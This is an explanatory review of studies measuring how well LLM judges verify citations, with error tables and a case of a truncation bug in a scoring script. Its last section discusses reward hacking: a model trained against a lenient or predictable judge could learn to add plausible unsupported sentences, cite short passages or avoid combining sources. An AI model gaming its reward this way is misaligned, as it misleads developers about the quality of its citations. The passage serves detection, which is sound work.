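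Six language models labelled the report's 624 pairs of claim and cited page. A human reviewer checked all the labels and decided the 115 pairs where the models disagreed about support. Only 18.4% of the pairs were judged to be supported, far below the share of claims the researchers had left unaltered, so many of the unaltered claims must have lacked support too.

Leung and colleagues compare the judges by F1, which combines the percentage of accepted claims that have support with the percentage of supported claims that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1. The eight judges scored from .649 for GPT-OSS-120B to .750 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their 95% intervals all overlapped with one another, and expensive judges were not consistently better. The judges may still differ in quality, since all eight judged the same pairs and a pair-by-pair comparison might reveal smaller differences. Claude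 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini were also among the six models that proposed the labels, which may have raised their scores, though the researchers don't think this explains the main findings.

Judges with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. The counts in this table follow from the published F1 scores and error rates.

| Judge | F1 | Accepted, of 115 supported claims | Accepted, of 509 unsupported claims |
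|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | .671 | 94 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .649 | 61 | 12 |

GPT-OSS-120B rejected almost half of the good citations. GPT-5.4-mini accepted most of them, but also accepted about six times as many bad ones as GPT-OSS-120B did.

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have similar F1 scores partly because so few claims in this report are supported. If both judges kept the same error rates on a report where 80% of claims are supported, their F1 scores would be about .88 and .69, respectively. Their error rates could also change on a report with ordinary AI mistakes, which may be harder or easier to spot than deliberate ones.

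Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is rejecting good citations, since they caught about 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error. GPT-5.4-mini is an exception, as it wrongly accepted 71 claims and wrongly rejected 21.

### When the scorer reads less than the annotators

Cochran compared two AI systems that answer questions about a set of 24 research papers. One retrieves passages from the papers, and the other consults a wiki that a language model compiled from them. GPT-5.4 scored each cited claim as supported, partial, contradicted or unsupported. Two annotators then judged 100 of the claims using the same definitions, including an instruction to be strict about partial support. They called 78 and 82 of the claims supported, while GPT-5.4 called 32 of the same claims supported.

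Part of this difference came from a programming error. The script gave GPT-5.4 only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage, while the annotators read the passages in full. Cochran corrected the error and reran the scoring. The published agreement figures imply that GPT-5.4 then labeled 47 of the 100 claims as supported.

| Rater | Claims called supported | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 |
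|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, shortened passages | 32 | 54 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4, full passages | 47 | 69 | 65 |
| Annotator 1 | 78 | – | 94 |
| Annotator 2 | 82 | 94 | – |

Before anyone labelled the claims, Cochran decided to trust the scorer only if it agreed with the annotators on at least 70% of the claims, with a kappa of at least .40. Even after the correction, the scorer narrowly missed this standard against one annotator and missed it by more against the other.

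The error had also changed which system looked better. Retrieved passages were about 2,500 characters long, while the wiki excerpts averaged about 430, so the cut affected almost all of the retrieval system's citations and none of the wiki's. With shortened passages, GPT-5.4 marked 18.9% of the retrieval system's cited claims and 40.2% of the wiki's as supported. With full passages, it marked 53.8% and 41.5% as supported. One annotator marked 78% of the sampled claims from each system as supported. The other marked 78% of the retrieval system's and 86% of the wiki's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

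In all the remaining disagreements, an annotator called the claim supported and GPT-5.4 called it partial or, in a few cases, contradicted. The scorer may be too strict, or it may have flagged small additions that the annotators overlooked, as 97 of 100 people did with "said the report". In the second case, it followed the instruction to be strict better than the annotators did. It is unclear which explanation is right, because nobody reviewed the disputed claims again.

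GPT-5.4 made at least one clear mistake in the first round of scoring. An answer gave a risk figure of 1.38, which GPT-5.4 marked as contradicting the 1.37 in the cited table. The table gives both figures, for two definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported both correctly. GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent, changing between 10% and 14% of its verdicts when run again on the same inputs. By comparison, the two annotators, choosing from the same four labels, disagreed with each other on 9% of the claims.

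Broad questions produced even less agreement. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 26 whole answers for groundedness on a scale from 1 to 10, the correlation between their rankings was only .04. It was .81 when they rated how well the answers connected findings from different papers, which was defined more concretely. Cochran warns that the study compared only four qualities, too few to show that the more concrete definition caused the higher agreement.

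### Harder claims and longer sources

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues asked whether a research paper supports what its reviewers say about it. Off-the-shelf NLI models had F1 scores below .24, averaged over four labels. Five prompted models, given retrieved passages, matched the human labels on 23% to 34% of 300 claims, less than the 36% they would have matched by always answering "partially supported".

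These results probably make the models look worse than they are. The 300 claims come from a set of 800 that the researchers labelled using the authors' replies to the reviewers, which the models couldn't see. An author may admit to a mistake or explain something that the paper leaves unclear, and a model can't work out a label that depends on such a reply. The researchers labelled 84 of the 800 claims "not determined" when they used the replies, and 359 when they used only the papers.

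The same models correctly judged 74% to 90% of the claims taken directly from the papers. But all of those claims are labeled "supported", so a judge that accepted every claim would have scored 100%.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Annotators labelled the claims using selected web pages and marked which ones directly answered the question. For "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a claim about whether callers are charged is a direct answer, while a claim about the cost of hospital treatment is a side remark.

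All six models tested were less accurate on direct answers than on side remarks. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so this weakness was hard to see in the average score. Scores also fell when the models had to find the relevant text in a longer source or in several sources.

Niwa and colleagues set the labels partly by majority vote, but if one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the others chose "not enough information", that annotator's label counted. This is sensible when annotators disagree about whether evidence exists, because two people can miss a sentence that a third can quote, but it would be a poor way to settle a disagreement about what the sentence means.

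### What a checker would teach as a reward

Leung and colleagues warn that when a judge's verdicts serve as the training reward, a model may learn to exploit a lenient judge. A strict judge would leave many good claims unrewarded and could teach the model to hedge too much or cite too little. They didn't train a model to test this, and the earlier studies they cite have mixed results. In one, gains under a weak judge did not carry over to stronger judges, while in another, a strong model improved a great deal under a weaker supervisor.

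Simple arithmetic shows how strictness could matter. Suppose that a model gains one point for each accepted claim, loses one for each rejected claim and gets nothing for a claim it leaves out. With the error rates from the PwC benchmark, the average rewards would be:

| Judge | Supported claim | Unsupported claim | Supported claim, if a rejection costs two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.63 | −0.72 | +0.45 |
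| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.06 | −0.95 | −0.41 |

Both judges reward supported claims more than unsupported ones, so both would push the model in roughly the right direction. But with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the model gets barely more reward for writing a supported claim than for omitting it. If the developer doubled the penalty to discourage errors, the model would get more reward by omitting claims that its sources support.

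This calculation treats the judge's mistakes as random, but mistakes that a model can predict probably matter more. If a judge always rejected arithmetic, the model could learn to write "two of the six piers" instead of "a third of the piers", which would do little harm. It could also learn to avoid combining sources, which would make a research agent less useful. If a judge always accepted plausible background, the model could learn to add sentences about lorries. Cochran's faulty script would have rewarded a model for citing short passages, or facts near the beginning of long ones, whether or not the full source supported the claim.

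Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, an NLI model's score may keep rising as a claim's wording gets closer to the source's, even after the claim is fully supported. A model trained on that score could learn to copy sentences it should have explained.

To detect such problems, a developer can have people check samples of the model's writing from before and after training. If the judge accepts more claims after training but the human raters don't, the model has probably learned to satisfy the judge rather than to cite well. The developer also has to remeasure the judge's error rates on the new writing, because training encourages the model to write the kinds of unsupported claims that the judge accepts.
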